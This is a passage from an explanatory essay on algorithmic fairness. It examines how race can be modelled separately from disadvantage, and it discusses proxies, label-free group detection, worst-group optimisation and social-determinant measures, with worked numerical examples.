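This is a good answer to the claim that a socially constructed race cannot be a cause in a model, and it describes the paradox clearly, but it does not let us remove the disadvantage and leave race in place. In these terms, M and S are lower-level features, and A = M × S is an alignment. Setting S to 0 in the detailed model also sets A to 0 in the simpler one, just as repainting a crimson object cyan makes it blue.

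However, causal consistency can help test a definition of race. Suppose the invented bank approves 40 per cent of applicants with the bodily marks and 60 per cent of those without them. Society then stops disadvantaging people with the marks, so A becomes 0 for everyone. If the bank now approves 60 per cent of both groups, the definition has captured what mattered to the bank.

But if one prejudiced loan officer keeps the rate for people with the marks at 50 per cent, that officer is still treating applicants differently because of their bodies, even though they all have A = 0. A researcher who looked only at A would miss this. The loan officer would resemble the admissions officer who disliked attached earlobes, because the prejudice would no longer be part of a wider pattern.

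### What the model leaves to judgement

Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves some moral choices to its users, beginning with which features belong to race. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a CV may change the race an employer infers, and so may changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, but the two changes may affect callbacks differently. A researcher who wants a single figure for the effect of race has to decide how to combine these effects and how much variation it is acceptable to hide.

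The researcher also has to decide whom to compare. Two CVs that differ only in the name may describe a common type of white applicant and a rare type of Black applicant, such as one who graduated from a mostly white school. Someone who believes that these Black graduates should have the same opportunities as their white classmates will still think the comparison is relevant.

The US Supreme Court justices split over a similar choice in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a case about an employer who fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, while the dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have been fired. Both sides imagined changing the employee's sex, but they disagreed about what else should stay the same.

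Another choice bears directly on the paradox. A researcher can ask how an employer would treat a person of a different race, or how the employer would treat the same person if race itself consisted of different things. Mossé and colleagues give the example of a girl called Oona, who is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. We can ask whether she could watch it if she were an adult, or whether she could watch it if childhood had different norms and parents did not supervise what children watch.

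Based on the second question, a researcher can take disadvantage out of a model's definition of race by replacing A = M × S with A = M. Everyone with the marks then still has A = 1 after S has fallen to 0. But using the letter A in both equations does not show that they describe the same category. Haslanger would say the new groups are not races, while Hardimon would say they were races all along. The model can represent either view but gives no reason to prefer one.

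Hu (2026) argues in an early draft of a book chapter, *Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena*, that causal research on race always depends on moral judgements. Suppose a company hires people whom its employees recommend, and the employees mostly know people of their own race. A researcher who holds recommendations constant may find that race has no effect on hiring. Another may count recommendations as one of the ways race affects hiring, and find a large effect. Hu thinks data alone cannot show which researcher is right.

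She also argues that looking only for a direct effect does not avoid the problem, because some further step always comes between race and the decision, such as the employer's hostility. If the researcher removes every such step, no effect remains. Mossé and colleagues agree that some of these choices are moral and want researchers to state them explicitly. Hu is less optimistic, because the people affected may not understand the technical work well enough to challenge it.

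### Proxies and control variables

Hu (2024), in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, asks when a decision based on features correlated with race, rather than on column A, is a decision on the basis of race. On her "thick constructivist" account, a race is a social position that people occupy because of certain bodily traits and that certain statistical regularities indicate. A decision based on the correlations that constitute this position is therefore a decision on the basis of race.

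If living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of the social position of Black Americans, a bank that rejects applicants because of their postcode is acting on race, even if it never learns what they look like. This is a principled reason to object to proxies, but only to those whose correlation with race is part of that position. Defining race this way also makes the paradox harder to avoid, because a programme that ended all such correlations would end the position that defines the group.

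*A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* (Rose, 2022) shows how a related problem affects economists' measurements of discrimination. In Rose's model, a decision-maker sees a person's characteristics, X, and forms an impression of the person's race, r(X), which runs from 0 for people who seem most "white" to 1 for those who seem most "Black". The decision can depend on r(X), which is discrimination, and on X directly. For example, a criminal record might lead a judge to expect future crime, but it might also make the defendant seem more Black to the judge. Economists cannot separate these effects using only data on the judge's decisions.

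One solution is to find what Rose calls a racial instrument, something that changes how people perceive race but gives them no other reason to decide differently. Researchers usually use names, although names also signal class. In research by Gaddis that Rose cites, about 80 per cent of children named Bria and about 80 per cent of those named Tamika were Black according to birth records, but Brias' mothers were nearly four times as likely to have some college education. Fewer than 30 per cent of people surveyed associated Bria with being Black, compared with nearly 90 per cent for Tamika. A researcher who chose only names from well-educated families would therefore reduce the difference in perceived race as well as the difference in class.

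Control variables can have the same effect. Economists often compare Black and white workers with similar education and test scores, and treat any remaining wage gap as a better measure of discrimination. Rose did this for 1,905 Americans in their late twenties and early thirties, controlling for sex, birth year, region, education and aptitude scores. Interviewers had noted their skin shade, and listeners had guessed their race from recordings of their speech.

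| Difference between Black and white workers | Before controls | After controls | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages (log points, roughly per cent) | 24.8 | 4.7 | 81% |
| Share of listeners who thought the speaker was Black (percentage points) | 28.4 | 11.1 | 61% |
| Skin shade (on a ten-point scale) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 5% |

The first row suggests that differences in skills account for most of the wage gap, but it may overstate their share because the controls also made the two groups sound much more alike. If employers see workers as Black because of their speech, part of the fall in the wage gap came from comparing workers whose perceived race differed less. Rose calculates that, on that assumption, the reduction due to the controls would be about 40 per cent smaller.

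Controlling for things connected with disadvantage thus made the groups less distinct, much as we would expect from the paradox. This is only indirect evidence of what would happen if the disadvantage ended, because Rose compared different people rather than following people whose circumstances improved. The change was also very uneven, since the groups' speech became much harder to tell apart but their average skin shades still differed by more than four points out of ten.

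## Can disadvantaged groups be found without racial labels?

The methods described so far all need a racial label, or something that stands in for one, such as the name on a CV. Benthall and Haynes proposed leaving the labels out and using an algorithm to detect groups that live apart from one another and differ in appearance, class and ancestry. Researchers would then run the usual fairness tests on those groups. Benthall and Haynes call the groups "race-like" because they should roughly match the races in a segregated society. Other researchers try to help whichever group a model serves worst, without finding out who belongs to it. If either approach worked, researchers could reduce disadvantage without first deciding what race is.

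### The case against both using and ignoring race

Benthall and Haynes argue that ignoring race passes on racial inequality, while using racial labels reifies the categories. They meant their proposal to avoid both problems.

A Dutch scandal illustrates the danger of ignoring race. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the government agency that pays student grants, scored students on the risk that they were claiming money for living away from home while staying with their parents. The score depended only on a student's age, type of education and distance from the parents' address. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the score still disadvantaged students with family origins outside Europe, and that this went unnoticed for more than ten years. In 2024 the education minister apologised and announced 61 million euros in compensation.

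Watson-Daniels (2024) warns in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* that neutral language can also make racial inequality look reasonable. For example, someone might explain segregated neighbourhoods by saying that people naturally prefer to live near others like themselves. This explanation mentions neither racial hierarchy nor the housing policies that kept some people out of some neighbourhoods.

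The other half of the dilemma is about systems that use racial labels to reduce inequality. Benthall and Haynes write that such systems are in the "paradoxical position of making the unequal equal", which is close to the paradox Abdu and colleagues later described. Benthall and Haynes add that using the labels invites political opposition, and that others can use the same labels for racist purposes.

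Facebook once had a feature called "ethnic affinity", which sorted American users into groups such as African American and Hispanic according to the pages and posts they engaged with. ProPublica discovered that advertisers could use it to exclude these groups from housing adverts, which the Fair Housing Act forbids. Facebook said the feature did not record race, but later withdrew it. Researchers then found that advertisers could still discriminate on the platform by other means, even without these labels.

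### How segregation could keep race going

Benthall and Haynes think that race and inequality sustain each other in a cycle:

1. People and institutions assign racial categories to human bodies.
2. Those categories affect where people live and whom they know.
3. The separated groups get different opportunities and have different outcomes.
4. People form racial categories from these unequal outcomes and from the appearance, ancestry and class of those who have them. They then assign the categories to others.

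Giving separated groups similar results would interrupt the cycle at the third step, and doing so without racial labels would avoid adding to the first. Benthall and Haynes admit that the cycle is an oversimplification drawn from the sociological literature, and that they are only hypothesizing about how such a system would affect it.

The evidence they cite for the fourth step is mixed. Saperstein and Penner found that Americans' recorded race sometimes changed after events such as going to prison or receiving welfare. Kramer and colleagues replied that errors in the records could explain this. A study in Hungary found that people of mixed descent were more likely to identify as Roma when they were in economic hardship.

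Another study they cite, by Chetty and colleagues, compared Black and white children who lived on the same block, went to the same school and had two parents with similar incomes, education and wealth. The Black children were still less likely to move up the income scale and more likely to move down it, entirely because of differences between Black and white boys. This suggests that segregation is only part of the problem, and that a method that detects only separation between neighbourhoods will miss some of the inequality.

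### Do racial statistics entrench race?

The objection to using labels depends on the claim that racial statistics help keep racial categories in place. Hanna and colleagues support this claim mainly with history. In 1977 the US government adopted a standard list of five racial and ethnic groups for its own agencies. The list spread to schools, charities and many large companies, and may explain the categories used in Broward County. Benthall and Haynes add that civil rights law reused categories that earlier governments had created to subjugate people.

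Hanna and colleagues also cite many critics of racial categories in medicine and genetics. These critics argue that researchers who use race without explaining it encourage people to look for biological causes of illness, when the real causes may be poverty or discrimination. Geneticists have warned customers of ancestry-testing companies not to treat their results as a race, but some customers do.

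This evidence shows that official categories spread and that people misread them. It only weakly supports the stronger claim that collecting racial statistics makes race more entrenched. A direct test would compare people or places with such statistics to similar ones without them, but both papers rely on history and examples.

A government can use its statistics to loosen racial categories as well as to entrench them. The American census began letting people state their own race in 1960 and choose more than one in 2000, after interracial parents had campaigned for their children to have that option.

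The harm from having no statistics is easier to show. In the Dutch case, the auditors could confirm who had lost out only because the national statistics office supplied figures on students' origins.

### Finding a group from a map

Sociologists usually measure segregation with labels. The most common measure is the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black people in district i, and W and B are the citywide totals. The index is 0 if both groups are spread across the districts in the same proportions, and 1 if they never share a district. Benthall and Haynes object that somebody has to decide who is white and who is Black before calculating the index.

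Their alternative has six steps:

1. Record features that lead people to assign a race, such as skin colour, class and national origin. Each feature is 1 if a person has it and 0 if not.
2. Add up the features of everyone in each district, and adjust the totals so that large and small districts are comparable.
3. Calculate the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of features that varies most from district to district.
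4. Use the same weights to give each person a score.
5. Choose a threshold, and put everyone above it in one group and everyone else in the other.
6. Use the two groups as A in a fairness test or intervention.

Suppose a city has four districts with 100 residents each:

| District | Share with darker skin | Share with low income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
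| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Both columns average 0.5. Subtracting this average leaves (0.4, 0.3), (0.3, 0.4), (−0.4, −0.3) and (−0.3, −0.4). The two features rise and fall together, so the combination that varies most gives them equal weight. By convention the squares of the weights add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The four districts score about 0.49, 0.49, −0.49 and −0.49. The squares of these scores add up to 0.98, and the squares of all the deviations to 1. The first component therefore accounts for 98 per cent of the variance, and skin colour and income can almost be treated as one measurement.

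The next step needs to know which features each person has. Suppose the 400 residents are as follows:

| Skin | Income | People | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | Low | 160 | 1.41 |
| Darker | Higher | 40 | 0.71 |
| Lighter | Low | 40 | 0.71 |
| Lighter | Higher | 160 | 0 |

With a threshold of 1, the group includes only the 160 people with both features and leaves out 40 darker-skinned people with higher incomes. With a threshold of 0.5, it includes all 200 darker-skinned people, but also 40 lighter-skinned people with low incomes. No threshold picks out exactly the darker-skinned residents, and Benthall and Haynes give no rule for choosing a threshold.

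They also ask for each district's totals to be "normalized" without saying how. The example divides them by the number of residents. Normalizing can also mean scaling each district's pair of numbers to the same length, but that would ruin the result because a district with shares of 0.9 and 0.8 would become identical to one with shares of 0.09 and 0.08. The first component in the example would then contrast skin colour with income rather than combine them.

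Benthall and Haynes sketch a second version for social networks. It adds together the features of each pair of connected people and calculates the principal components of those sums. If friends tend to be alike, many pairs will consist of two people with both features or two people with neither. Researchers can then measure how separate the groups are with the assortativity coefficient, which compares the share of ties inside groups with the share expected by chance. If two groups have equal numbers of ties and 80 per cent of all ties are inside a group, the coefficient is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. It would be 0 if people made friends regardless of group, and 1 if they made friends only within their own.

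### What happens when incomes rise or districts mix?

Low income partly defines the group in the example, so raising incomes can change who belongs to it. Suppose a bank approves 30 per cent of people with low incomes and 70 per cent of everyone else, whatever their skin colour. A programme then lifts 80 of the 160 people with both features out of low income, 40 each in districts 1 and 2.

| Group compared with everyone else | Approval gap before | Approval gap after |
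|---|---|---|
| The original 160 people with both features | 33 points | 13 points |
| Whoever has both features at the time | 33 points | 35 points |
| Whoever has either feature at the time | 33 points | 20 points |
| People with darker skin | 24 points | 8 points |

The paradox returns in the second row, where the gap widens although nobody is worse off, because the 80 people who gained have left the group. In the third row, they stay in the group because their skin colour alone puts them above the lower threshold. The paradox therefore returns only to the extent that membership depends on things a programme can change.

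Benthall and Haynes want the groups to adapt to changes in the population, so a researcher might also recalculate the component. After the programme, the four districts' low-income shares are 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Districts now differ much more in skin colour than in income, and the weights become about 0.92 for darker skin and 0.38 for low income. A threshold of 0.65 would now select all 200 darker-skinned people and nobody else.

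This is an advantage, since the definition depends less on income as incomes become more equal. But it makes comparisons over time harder. Part of the reported fall in the gap from 33 points to 8 would come from comparing different people, since the gap for darker-skinned people was only 24 points at the start.

If the city became fully integrated, every district would have shares of 0.5 and 0.5. Nothing would vary between districts, so the method would find no component and no group. This fits the proposal's aim of social integration. Yet every darker-skinned person could still have a low income, and every lighter-skinned person a higher one. The bank's approval gap would then be 40 points, larger than before, and the method would not identify anyone to help.

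Real districts always differ slightly, so the calculation would nearly always produce a first component. Researchers would have to decide how much variation counts as segregation.

### Would the groups still be about race?

Benthall and Haynes did not implement or test their method. They suggest checking it by collecting racial labels for one population and seeing how well the components match them. A poor match might mean that the method does not address racial inequality, but they say it could also reveal a form of discrimination that nobody has yet recognised. A researcher would need other evidence of discrimination to tell which was true.

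Hanna and colleagues agree with much of the paper and like that the measure concerns a specific form of inequality, but they think replacing race with race-like categories would be "a grave error". Race is socially constructed, but people use it to sort one another, and institutions act on it. For example, the 40 darker-skinned people with higher incomes fall outside the group at the higher threshold, but a police officer could still stop them because of their skin colour.

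Hanna and colleagues also argue that a measure of neighbourhood segregation may make little sense in criminal justice, education or employment, where race works differently. This argument is less convincing, because it leaves out the network version, which researchers could apply to classmates or co-workers. Still, they would need to choose a suitable network and features for each setting.

Another objection is that people will treat the inferred groups as races, as they do with the results of ancestry tests. If so, the method does not escape the dilemma. It might even make reification worse, because a group detected by an algorithm could seem more natural than one recorded by a clerk.

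Finally, Hanna and colleagues ask who classifies people and for what purpose. A designer has to choose the features, and Benthall and Haynes choose appearance, class and ancestry because these lead people to assign a race. The method therefore avoids racial labels but still needs a theory of race. It also needs data on people's bodies and origins, perhaps taken from photographs, and many people would consider that data at least as sensitive as a racial label.

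### Dutch students and social networks

Holstege and colleagues later tested a related idea on real data by reanalysing the Dutch grant scores without using students' origins. They looked for unequal treatment rather than segregation. Their method starts with all students in one cluster, finds the cluster in which the treatment varies most, splits it into groups of similar students, and repeats. They found the clusters using 80 per cent of the data and tested the differences on the rest, so that they would be less likely to mistake chance patterns for bias.

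For 2014 the method produced three clusters:

| Cluster | Students | Scored as high risk | Estimated share with non-European origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

Students in the third cluster were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. The auditors had no record of any individual's origins, so they used national statistics to estimate the share of students with non-European origins (last column). The result is encouraging because the worst-treated cluster also had by far the highest share of these students.

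However, the cluster is a poor substitute for the missing label. By these estimates, it contains about 14,000 of the roughly 41,000 students with non-European origins, or about a third. Most of its members have Dutch or other European origins. A remedy for this cluster alone would miss most of the people the minister apologised to. Holstege and colleagues recommend the method only as a starting point for human experts.

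This kind of audit can avoid the paradox. The auditors find the cluster through unequal treatment, but they can then describe it by education, age and distance from home. If DUO stopped scoring these students as high risk, they would still fit the description, and the auditors could check whether the students' treatment had improved.

Liu, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Group fairness without demographics using social networks*, measure fairness without forming groups. They rely on people's tendency to connect with others like themselves. For each person, their method averages outcomes across the network, giving more weight to people who are closer. It then measures how unequal these averages are. If loans went mainly to one circle of friends, the averages would be high in that circle and low elsewhere.

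One test used 1,222 political blogs from 2004, which linked mostly to blogs from the same party. The researchers first gave every good outcome to one side, then changed outcomes until the averages were more equal. The method never used the blogs' party labels, but it reduced a standard measure of inequality between the parties from 0.85 to 0.04 by changing 32 per cent of the outcomes.

Because the method defines no groups, it has no disadvantaged group that could become empty. But friendships also depend on hobbies, workplaces and many other things unrelated to disadvantage, which can distort the result. For a simple case with two equal groups, Liu and colleagues calculate that if these other influences are as strong as the one that matters, a true inequality of 0.2 could appear as anything from 0.05 to 0.4. They tested the method on political party, department, country and gender, so its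 performance on race remains uncertain.

They also compared it with the more obvious approach of dividing a network into communities and treating these as groups. This worked badly on the political blogs because the algorithm produced some tiny, disconnected communities. A rule that protects the worst-off community then depends on a few people whom almost nothing can reach. Benthall and Haynes's network version also divides people into groups, so it might have a similar problem.

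In *Clustering via Information Access in a Network*, Beilinson, Friedler and colleagues (2020) move further away from race by grouping people according to how information, such as news of a job, reaches them. They suggest that a good position in a network is itself a form of privilege. These groups could be useful for deciding where to advertise a vacancy, whether or not they match any racial group.

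### Helping whoever does worst

A different approach is to make a model as good as possible for the group it serves worst. Suppose 90 per cent of a speech recogniser's users belong to one group and 10 per cent to another. Version 1 gets 5 per cent of words wrong for the large group and 30 per cent for the small one, an average of 7.5 per cent. Version 2 gets 8 and 12 per cent wrong, an average of 8.4 per cent. Ordinary training would favour version 1 for its lower average, but a worst-group rule would favour version 2 because it cuts the small group's error rate from 30 to 12 per cent.

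The philosopher John Rawls argued that a just society should make its worst-off group as well off as possible. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to machine learning. If the groups are known, this means minimising the highest average loss among them, where loss measures how badly the model does for a person. The paper shows how to do something similar without knowing who belongs to which group, or even how many groups there are.

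Their method needs only a guess at the size of the smallest group, such as 20 per cent of users. It trains the model to do well under the worst possible weighting of users, where the guess determines how much more weight some users can have than others. They prove that no group of at least that size can then have an average loss above the average under this worst weighting.

In practice, the method chooses a cut-off, η, and minimises the average of this quantity:

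(loss − η)² if the loss is above η, and 0 otherwise

With a cut-off of 0.5, a user with a loss of 0.4 counts for nothing, one with 0.6 counts for 0.01, and one with 0.8 counts for 0.09. Training therefore concentrates on the users for whom the model does worst.

Hashimoto and colleagues were particularly concerned that people who get poor results may stop using a system. The next version of the model then has less data on people like them and does even worse for them. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and almost equal accuracy. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, hardly anyone from one group was left. The researchers' method retained both groups and kept accuracy at about 80 per cent.

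Hashimoto and colleagues also tested their method on software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained the software on tweets in African-American English and standard American English, and 1,000 online workers each used it to retype tweets of one kind. For the African-American English tweets, the median satisfaction score rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers willing to keep using the software rose from 70 to 85 per cent. Both figures fell slightly for the standard English tweets. The workers stood in for users of each dialect, and the researchers simulated the long-term effects from their answers.

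They call the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or university admissions, because the people it protects may not be those who have suffered historical discrimination. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem in their survey of this research, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*. The "worst-off group" may consist mostly of people whose cases the model happened to get wrong, and a few unusual cases can have a large influence. At a bank, the group might include borrowers of every race who defaulted unexpectedly, and helping them would do little about racial disadvantage.

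One advantage of a worst-group rule over a rule of equality is that it does not require making some people worse off when this helps nobody. Than (2026) proves in *No-Free-Fairness* that if some uncertainty makes a group harder to serve, equalising losses between that group and everyone else raises the average loss to at least the lowest level achievable for that group. If the lowest error rate any speech recogniser could achieve were 20 per cent of words for one group and 5 per cent for everyone else, equality would require an error rate of at least 20 per cent for everybody. A worst-group rule would accept 20 per cent for the first group and 5 per cent for everyone else.

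### Can one rule be fair to every possible group?

Researchers who distrust racial categories might hope for a rule that is fair however people are grouped. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) cites both Benthall and Haynes, and Hanna and colleagues, among the reasons for wanting one. The paper studies software that turns blurred photographs into sharp ones. One such program, PULSE, had become notorious for turning a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man.

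One possible rule for software that reconstructs blurred faces is that each group's faces should be equally likely to come out as that group. White faces should come out white as often as Asian faces come out Asian. Jalal and colleagues prove that this can be impossible when groups overlap. Suppose the software meets the rule for white, South Asian and East Asian people at a rate of 80 per cent. Of 100 South Asian faces, 80 come out South Asian, and perhaps 10 come out East Asian and 10 white, so 90 come out Asian. If the same happens to East Asian faces, the rate for Asians as a whole is 90 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for white people, which breaks the rule. The proof covers any case in which the blurred images do not fully distinguish the two Asian groups. Only perfect reconstruction would satisfy the rule for every possible grouping.

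Another proposed rule does work for every grouping. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the person in a blurred image belongs to a group, the software should produce a face from that group 70 per cent of the time. It can do this by choosing at random among the possible faces, giving likelier faces a higher chance.

A test with pictures of cats and dogs shows the drawback. The software had learned from a collection that was 80 per cent dogs. PULSE turned 101 of 125 cats into dogs, but only 10 of 500 dogs into cats. Choosing at random produced similar numbers of errors, 70 on cats and 59 on dogs, but these were 56 per cent of the cats and 12 per cent of the dogs. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that when there are two groups, the smaller will always have the higher error rate under this rule. Correcting that would require knowing which individuals belong to the smaller group.

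Their impossibility result does not apply directly to bank loans, because a loan is the same for everybody, while the good outcome for a photograph depends on the person's group. If a bank approves 60 per cent of South Asian and 60 per cent of East Asian applicants, it has automatically approved 60 per cent of Asian applicants. The reverse does not hold, since rates of 80 and 40 per cent could also average 60. A bank also cannot achieve demographic parity for every conceivable group, because one such group is the people it has refused, so somebody still has to decide which groups matter.

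### Why moving membership does less harm here

These worst-group and overlapping-group methods were all developed for reasons other than answering the paradox. Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to help minority users of services that do not record demographic data. Wang and colleagues list similar reasons for working without labels, including privacy law, users who prefer not to answer, and American rules that restrict lenders' collection of data on applicants' race.

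A worst-group rule nevertheless works well when people move in and out of the worst-off group. It does not require two groups to become equal, so it still makes sense after everyone in today's worst-off group has done well and others have taken their place. In the example with ten incomes, lifting two people out of the disadvantaged group widened the gap but left the average of the three poorest people at 20. Success cannot make this result look worse, because the average can fall only if someone becomes poorer.

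Losing people from the data altogether is a greater danger. If the users a speech recogniser serves worst stop using it, the average loss among those who remain may fall even though the software has not improved. This is why Hashimoto and colleagues try to keep dissatisfied users from leaving.

The rule also doesn't identify who the worst-off people are. They could all be Black this year and all be white next year, with the same loss for the worst group in both years. Researchers would still need a record of race to find out whether racial inequality had changed.

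## Can race and disadvantage be measured separately?

Researchers could record race separately from disadvantage. In the equation A = M × S, M stands for the bodily marks that a society treats as racial, and S stands for the disadvantage it attaches to them. The paradox arises because the single variable A has to represent both. If the data had separate columns for M and S, S could fall to 0 for everyone and M would still divide people into the same groups.

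Several proposals would move the field toward measuring race and disadvantage separately, though nobody seems to have offered them as answers to the paradox. Some specify more exactly what a dataset's race column records. Others measure disadvantage directly, with or without a race column.

### What a race column can record

Hanna and colleagues argue that "race" is several variables, which can classify the same person differently. They adapt a list of these from *The multiple dimensions of race* (Roth, 2016) and match each one with outcomes it may help to study.

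| Dimension | What it records | Usual measurement | Outcomes it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | How people describe their own race | An open question | Voting, friendships, choice of neighbourhood |
| Self-classification | The box people tick on a form | A question with fixed options | Population change, rates of disease |
| Observed race, by appearance | What others take a person to be at first sight | An interviewer's first impression | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
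| Observed race, by interaction | What others conclude from language, accent or surname | An interviewer's judgement after talking | Discrimination at work and in housing |
| Reflected race | What people think others take them to be | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair, eyes and other features | An interviewer's rating, or a colour scale | Discrimination, segregation, health care |

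Roth's own list also includes ancestry. Hanna and colleagues left it out because many geneticists and sociologists object to using "race" for genetic ancestry.

*Beyond the Boxes, Part 3*, an article from the population health association IAPHS, quotes Roth's description of a man called Salvador. He believes Americans see him as Hispanic because of his accent and name. On the census he ticks "White", because no option fits him and, in Puerto Rico, his mixed ancestry let him consider himself closer to white than to Black. If a landlord turned him away after a phone call, a researcher with only his census form would count him as a white man who was refused.

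### Police stops under two definitions of race

A study of racial profiling needs observed race based on appearance, because an officer often decides to stop someone before learning anything else about them. Suppose 1,000 people drive through a town and officers see 200 of them as Black. The officers stop 20 per cent of these drivers and 10 per cent of the others.

Suppose also that 200 of the drivers tick "Black" on the census, but officers see only 160 of them as Black. The other 40 drivers whom officers see as Black tick a different box. Some of these 40 might be Dominican immigrants, since Mickel notes that people in the Dominican Republic use "Black" to describe Haitians.

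| Drivers | Number | Stopped | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers see them as Black | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Officers do not | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| They tick "Black" | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| They tick another box | 800 | 84 | 10.5% |

The officers behave identically in both halves of the table, but the gap is 10 points by observed race and 7.5 by self-classification. A researcher using census answers would miss a quarter of the profiling.

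This also changes how to judge the mismatches between defendants' race in court files and in census data. They are a serious problem for a study of the population, but the officer's label may be better for a study of profiling, provided that the officer recorded a first impression and didn't copy the label from an older file.

Lenders and insurers often have no data on race, so their auditors infer it. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) studied BIFSG, a common method that guesses a person's race from their first name, surname and address. Using linked voter and insurance records from North Carolina, it found that the method's errors vary with the racial makeup and wealth of the postcode area. Analyses that use the guessed categories tend to underestimate racial gaps, even when most of the guesses are right.

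Inferring race from an address also means that people can again change groups when their circumstances change. A Black family that moves to a mostly white area becomes more likely to be classified as white, although its members' race has not changed. If Black families who prosper often make such a move, the people the method still classifies as Black will be poorer on average than Black people as a whole.

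Hanna and colleagues say researchers should collect more than one measure of race where they can. *Capturing Complexity in the United States* (2012) supports this with a study of inequality that measured race both by people's own answers and by how others classified them. Together, the two measures revealed more complex patterns of advantage and disadvantage than standard methods could.

The table of dimensions is less helpful for a bank whose model uses neither faces nor names. No one observes the applicant, so no single dimension of race explains the decision. Any racial gap would come from the applicant's income, debts and address, which reflect years of treatment by teachers, employers and landlords. The relevant variable would be how other people have seen her throughout her life, which loan files don't record.

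Sometimes injustice is visible without data on each person's race. Hanna and colleagues cite a survey by Rashida Richardson and colleagues of predictive policing in 13 American jurisdictions. In nine, the software used data that the police had produced while under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. Hanna and colleagues use the survey to argue for studying the effects of racism rather than the effects of race, as many public health researchers now do.

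### Measuring the disadvantage of places

The complaint that fairness methods treat race as a fixed attribute is still current, and *Fairness Theatre* (2026) repeats it. The most developed proposal for measuring disadvantage directly comes from Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*. They want researchers to measure structural injustice, meaning the ways in which institutions and surroundings compound earlier injustices, through variables called social determinants. A social determinant has to meet three conditions:

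1. It describes a setting that people share, such as a neighbourhood or a school district, rather than a person.
2. It varies between settings largely because of social forces, such as decisions about funding.
3. If it is an average over people, the boundaries of the setting do not depend on those people's characteristics.

School funding per pupil in a postcode area meets all three conditions. The postcode itself fails the second because it is only a label. Tang and colleagues point out that a government can't improve a postcode the way it can improve the area's schools.

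The third condition gives some protection against moving membership, since a postcode area keeps its boundaries when its schools improve. But if rich people move in and poor people move out, the area will look less deprived even though nobody is better off.

The definition also allows some social determinants to depend on race. Tang and colleagues count the racial composition of a postcode area as a social determinant because postal officials drew the boundaries for reasons other than race. They do not count the racial composition of districts on the old "redlining" maps, because the mapmakers drew those boundaries according to residents' race. Yet calculating either figure requires someone to decide who is Black. A researcher who wants to keep M and S separate would do better to leave racial composition out of S.

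### When a quota misses poor applicants

Tang and colleagues use a model of college admissions to argue that a remedy based on race alone can create new injustice. Applicants come from a rich region, where scores tend to be higher, or a poor one, where minority applicants are relatively concentrated. A selective college reserves places for minority applicants at least in proportion to their numbers.

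They prove that the quota sets a higher bar for majority applicants from the poor region than for minority applicants from the rich region, unless the regions are unequal enough. Whether they are unequal enough depends on how two ratios compare. The first is the share of rich-region applicants who reach a given score divided by the share of poor-region applicants who reach it, taken at the score that makes this ratio largest. The second equals the minority admission rate divided by the majority admission rate.

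Suppose 200 minority and 800 majority applicants compete for 100 places, and the college reserves 30 places for the minority. It admits 15 per cent of minority applicants (30 of 200) and 8.75 per cent of majority applicants (70 of 800), so the second ratio, between these admission rates, is about 1.7. If applicants from the rich region are at most 1.3 times as likely to reach any given score, the theorem guarantees that the quota will treat the poor region's majority applicants more harshly than the rich region's minority applicants. The guarantee no longer holds if applicants from the rich region are twice as likely to reach some score.

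The harm therefore becomes harder to avoid as the regions become more equal, which Tang and colleagues call a paradox. This paradox has the same source as the one Abdu and colleagues pointed out, because the quota uses a single variable for both race and disadvantage. With greater equality between regions, race becomes a worse guide to who went to a bad school.

However, the model assumes that race makes no difference to academic preparation within a region. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out discrimination within a region or a school. In the model, a minority applicant from the rich region has no disadvantage, so it can't be used to judge whether she deserves help. The model shows what goes wrong if disadvantage depends entirely on place, but it doesn't show whether that is true.

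### What race-only audits overlook

Tang and colleagues also use real data to show how much income can differ among people of the same race and sex. They sorted areas of California by the Area Deprivation Index, which ranks places by social and economic disadvantage. The median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived.

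Some of this is unsurprising because the index uses the incomes of an area's residents. The figures show that race and sex do not determine how badly off someone is. To find out whether area could replace race, a researcher would also have to compare Black and white women in the same areas.

Their hospital data are more persuasive. They examined about 54,000 breast screening records from a single American health system spanning several counties. White women in poorer areas had their first screening on average more than three years later than white women in richer areas, although the system gave the same advice everywhere. An audit by race and sex would miss this gap because both groups were white women.

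Tang and colleagues then simulated 100,000 people in a poor region and gave 10,000 of them a first screening. When people were screened at the ages typical of the poor region, the screening was early enough to help in 1,367 cases. At the ages typical of the rich region, it was early enough in 1,461 cases, about 7 per cent more. They say the simulation simplifies how cancer develops and does not show what causes the delay.

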